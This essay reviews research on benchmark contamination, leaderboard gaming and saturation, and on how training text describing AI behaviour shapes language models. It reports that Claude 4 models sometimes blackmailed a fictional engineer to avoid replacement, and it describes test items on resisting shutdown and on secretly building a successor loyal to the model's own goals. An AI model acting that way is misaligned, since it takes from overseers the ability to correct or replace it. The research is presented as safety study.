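Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test questions in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one reworded version of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No single filtering method they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the reworded questions they found.

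They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, which it had not seen. When reworded problems made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, which they estimate is a realistic rate, accuracy on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.

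This gain would look real on a fresh test in the same format, which is why the researcher in the example needed a second test. Spiesberger and colleagues used a benchmark of detective puzzles as their second test, and Olmo 3 did not improve on it. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the puzzles may have been too hard for Olmo 3, which scored 28% when guessing would score about 24%. The effect also varied, and the gain on unseen MBPP problems was only 7 points.

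Small changes to familiar tasks can also reveal this kind of practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a test in which researchers altered 89 programming tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. But the altered tasks may be harder for any model, and separating the two explanations would require one that was never trained on the originals.

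### Private tests and published winners

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them. Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

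Choosing the best version selects for luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so we would expect a difference of this size by chance. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

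How much this matters in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades as new votes come in. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had collected 2,000 new votes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena's own leaderboard is in question and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on it.

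Private testing also gives companies more of the users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the version whose training data was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, were 66.5% and 65.9%, so the extra wins did not come with broader knowledge. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI model as its judge and is not the leaderboard itself. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve on one kind of question without improving on another.

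### When the top scores bunch together

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer reliably rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language benchmarks with the formula

saturation = e^(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the typical error in that gap. A result near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. They counted 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, with a result of at least 0.7.

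That figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 1,000 questions. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, about 32. The error is then 6 points and the saturation is 0.89. With all 1,000 questions, the error is about 1 point and the saturation is only 0.03. This choice hardly changes their ranking of the benchmarks by saturation, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category, out of five, under both methods.

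Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable link between a benchmark's saturation and how often it was cited or appeared in companies' reports, after controlling for its age. We would expect such a link if heavier use made benchmarks saturate faster. The most consistent predictors of saturation were age and the number of questions. They suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because they have had more exposure, but the same pattern would appear if models were improving at everything, in which case the scores would still be accurate.

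Scoring can also be part of the problem. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the top ten agents tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores still separate them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) changed the scoring in another way, by counting a question as right only if a model answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under the stricter scoring. Such a drop is not surprising, since a model that is right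 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The test was also built from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But it shows that two models with almost the same ordinary score can differ in how far a user can rely on them.

### Benchmarks that were poor from the start

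Some of a benchmark's faults may be there from the start, so its use did not cause them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to represent. Most of the benchmark papers defined that ability, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

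At least 27% of the benchmarks took some of their questions from whatever material was easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, and Goodhart's law wouldn't explain a later failure on them.

Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of six physics benchmarks in which experts found wrong reference answers and other errors in all of them. On the corrected questions, the best models came close to full marks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that repairs to Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that use the command line, raised the average success rate on one task from 5% to 80%. On another task, the rate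 fell from 53% to 37% because a broken checker had been accepting wrong answers.

### Why rankings often survive

Inflated scores can still put models in the right order. If a rival to the successor model in the example had been trained the same way, its score would also be 6 points too high, and the benchmark would still rank the two correctly. This may be why the networks that did worse on a recreated ImageNet test kept their order. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that contamination affects models differently but doesn't necessarily reorder a leaderboard. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when one developer's data contain far more of the test than its competitors' data do, as with ERNIE.

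Sometimes the easiest way for a model to do well on a benchmark is to learn the skill it tests. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that did as well on Zhang and colleagues' new questions as on the old ones. They doubt that the company kept the old questions out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to reason about such problems even if it has seen some of the answers.

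Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Its preferred explanation combines one general factor, which affects all six scores, with a separate factor for each benchmark. Across different groups of models, the general factor rose with model size more consistently than the raw scores did (0.97 versus 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work by Ho and others, who estimated a single capability scale from many benchmarks and found that it rose with the logarithm of compute.

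Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and this general factor is some evidence that benchmarks measure more than preparation for each test. But scores could also rise together because developers prepare for every popular benchmark, and larger models may be better at memorising as well as at reasoning. Tests with new questions are better evidence because they can separate these explanations. So far they suggest that contamination inflates some models' scores a lot but many others' hardly at all.

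### Hidden tests and renewed questions

The simplest protection is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of theirs, and Zhang and colleagues at first published just 50 examples. But researchers who test a company's model usually have to send the questions to that company's servers, and developers can still practise the format. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of further risks when private organisations hide parts of their evaluations. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but they had only four private ones, too few to show much. Private benchmarks can also become saturated because models improve, which secrecy isn't meant to prevent.

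Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench use recently published questions and programming problems, which older models cannot have trained on. But a recent question may repeat an older one. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions users sent to Chatbot Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, unless somebody runs the older models on the new test.

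Option prices stopped fitting the Black-Scholes formula after the 1987 crash, and traders could see the misfit in the volatility skew. But a contaminated benchmark score looks like any other high score, so the loss of accuracy can go unnoticed until somebody writes a new test. Researchers can then give the same models questions that nobody has trained on, whereas they cannot rerun the Chicago options market without the formula. The evidence that use has made some benchmark scores less accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that portfolio insurance caused the skew. The incentives to correct the error are weaker, though, because a company with an inflated score may go on attracting customers, while a trader who sold crash protection too cheaply risked ruin in the next crash.

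## AI systems trained on descriptions of AI

Besides benchmark questions, the training data of language models includes news reports, research papers and science fiction that describe how AI systems behave or might behave. These descriptions might affect a model more directly than a scaling law or a benchmark does, because the model learns from the text, while scaling laws and benchmarks affect AI through the people who use them.

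A model's behaviour is misaligned if it goes against what its developers intended, for example if the model deceives users or resists being shut down. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment when it happens partly because the model was trained on text describing AI systems that behave this way.

### From text to behaviour

The proposed mechanism works roughly like this:

1. The training text includes passages in which an AI faces a choice, such as whether to let engineers switch it off.
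2. By learning to predict these passages, the model learns what an AI character usually does.
3. Developers later give the model an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant".
4. When the model faces a similar choice, it produces what it has learned to expect from an AI.

Suppose the training text has 100 passages about an AI that is about to be switched off, and the AI resists in 60 of them. A model that copied these frequencies would resist 60% of the time. If developers added 100 passages in which the AI accepts being switched off, the figure would fall to 30%. Real models do more than count passages, and developers also change the models' behaviour in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

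Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested in March 2025 that even a blog post predicting that powerful models will have bad goals could make a model more likely to adopt them. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which he wrote as TurnTrout (2025), called for small experiments first, and for remedies such as adding more text about well-behaved AI. But Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the problem "pretty hypothetical".

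Some people have warned the AI Futures Project that stories like its scenario "AI 2027", in which AI systems escape human control, might help cause what they warn about. The project's response, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters much more than the pretraining text. It notes that Anthropic's model Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator.

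In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying either that Claude often cheats on tasks or that it never does. The version trained on the claim that Claude often cheats did so more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the difference. The AI Futures Project argues that one more story adds very little to the training text.

### One model, four sets of text

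Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from the beginning, on about 550 billion tokens each. The main models differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model had ordinary web text.
- The filtered model had the same text without most of the documents about AI. A keyword filter flagged about 9% of documents, and other web text replaced them.
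- The misalignment model had ordinary web text plus artificial documents in which AI systems behave badly. These made up about 1% of the total.
- The alignment model had a similar amount of artificial text in which AI systems face the same situations and behave well.

To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, based on a passage from "AI 2027", the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

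The artificial documents described the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, which is close to training on the test. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and no documents covered them, so they better test whether the effect spreads beyond the situations described.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. It includes a fifth model, whose training data included documents about badly behaved AI only in the last billion tokens. The post-training results are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

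| Training text | Base model, covered questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, covered questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misalignment, at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

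The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the clearest effect. The effect extended to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Post-training reduced the gap between the unfiltered and alignment models from 36 points to about 25. Further training on programming and multiple-choice questions barely changed the models' rates.

The evidence for self-fulfilling *mis*alignment is more mixed. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and not at all on the textbook questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model may have become more confused rather than more inclined to misbehave. But guessing can't explain the 74% for the model that got its documents at the end, which was still worse than the unfiltered model after post-training.

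After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout became better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to remove.

The filtered model provides the best evidence about human-written text. Removing that text reduced misaligned answers by 14 points before post-training, but by only 6 points afterwards on the covered questions. The filter also removed technical papers and neutral news about AI, so it isn't clear that stories about dangerous machines were responsible for the difference.

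The researchers trained each model only once because a training run cost about $35,000. The published margins of error cover differences in how the questions were worded, not differences between training runs, so a gap of 6 points could be partly due to chance. The alignment result is less likely to be due to chance, because the researchers trained six models with those documents, varying the timing and the filtering, and all six chose the misaligned answer less than 10% of the time before post-training.

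### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, partly failed to reproduce the result. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

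On the questions from the earlier study, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. They showed no consistent difference on more realistic tests, which included conversations chosen because they tend to produce deception and programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. In a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

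In the conversation tests, both copies did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

OpenAI's researchers also note that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The number of tokens may not fully explain the result, because about 500 million tokens at the end of training had large effects in the smaller models. The extensive reasoning training afterwards may also be a reason, which would fit the AI Futures Project's argument about post-training.

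In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer when the models were about to be replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training had covered conversations but not tasks in which the model acts by itself, so Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original training text. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as we would expect if safety training had mainly changed what the model associated with "Claude".

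They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good responses.

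The Next Web (2026) quotes a stronger claim from Anthropic, that the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment shows that adding good examples reduces blackmail, which doesn't establish that bad examples caused it. To test that, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without the stories about evil AI. The filtered model in the earlier study comes closest to such a test, but it was small and answered only multiple-choice questions.

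The two groups also got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues got poor results from stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. They suspect that too much of the text was about plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply the lesson to other situations. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because they explained the characters' reasons for acting well, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

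### Descriptions that change later training

Documents about AI can also affect what a model learns afterwards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended values.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use this kind of effect to contain bad behaviour. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode but normally elsewhere. They then trained it to give risky advice while telling it it was in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave misaligned responses in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had received the same instruction but not the documents.

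The documents therefore had an effect beyond that of the instruction. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, telling the model during training that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, did at least as well.

### Text about people

A model can also pick up behaviour from text that doesn't mention AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users but never with polite ones. When all the stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

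Models in these experiments copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, apparently because helpful characters are more like an AI assistant. This complicates the mechanism in step 2, because a model's idea of how an assistant behaves may come partly from descriptions of people who resemble one, and these would remain even if every mention of AI were removed from the training text.

Descriptions of AI users in training data can also affect how a model interprets their requests. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of one model on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI. The copy trained to expect exploitative users attributed bad intentions to users in 78% of harmless requests, while the other copies did so in at most 2%. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed those documents'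 view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% without them.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on the earlier study's documents about misaligned AI. This copy rarely endorsed the claim that users are exploitative, and it behaved differently in a game about sharing fish stocks. A model seems to learn about AI separately from the people who use it.

### The advantage of a controlled comparison

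In these experiments, researchers can run the same system with and without the description, which nobody could do for the Chicago options exchange. They can keep the model's design, other training text and post-training nearly constant, and give every copy the same test.

Experiments can also rule out reverse causation. Outside experiments, people write about AI misbehaving partly because AI has misbehaved, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show which caused which. In an experiment, the researchers decide what the documents say, so any consistent difference between the copies of the model must come from the documents or from chance in training. Repeated training runs can show how much is due to chance.

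To test whether grim text of any kind would make a model suspicious, Kumar and colleagues trained other copies, as controls, on accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. Those copies described users as manipulative in about 4% of cases, compared with 36% for the copy trained on accounts of exploitative users.

This control made the experiments less realistic. The artificial documents were written for the experiments, often about the same situations as the test questions, and were far more concentrated than ordinary writing about AI. Even 1% of the training text came to about 5 billion tokens. A single essay or novel is a tiny fraction of that, so the AI Futures Project's "drop in the ocean" argument still holds for individual authors, though it is weaker for everything people have written about AI combined.

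### Whether the descriptions came true

Changing the documents changed the models' answers, so the experiments clearly show an effect. Whether it is Barnesian performativity depends on what the documents describe. If they describe AI systems as behaving well in certain situations, and the system described is the model trained on them, then using the description made it more accurate. The alignment model's answers matched its documents much more closely than the unfiltered model's did, both before and after post-training. This is good evidence of a Barnesian effect on answers to test questions.

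Adding documents about badly behaved AI at the end of training made the model more like the AI they described, but adding them throughout training made it less like that AI after post-training. The second effect would be counterperformativity if it holds up in repeated runs.

MacKenzie's definitions apply only loosely here, because developers use the documents as training material rather than as a guide to how AI behaves. Ortmann's broader term, "reflexive" performativity, fits better.

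The documents about exploitative users changed how the model treated users, but they describe users rather than the model, and nobody tested whether people became more exploitative. Kumar and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which reports on how people use AI help train the next models. The loop would make those reports more accurate only if people behaved worse in response to a model that was suspicious of them.

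A Barnesian effect remains unproven for AI systems in everyday use. OpenAI's results suggest that later training can remove the effect in realistic tests, while Anthropic's suggest that good examples can have lasting benefits. Neither company compared models trained with and without the descriptions of AI already on the internet.

Descriptions of AI misbehavior also reach people, who may respond by trying to prevent it. Anthropic's published study of blackmail gave future models more text about an AI that blackmails, but the failures it described led the company to change its safety training. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did not blackmail anyone in the same tests.
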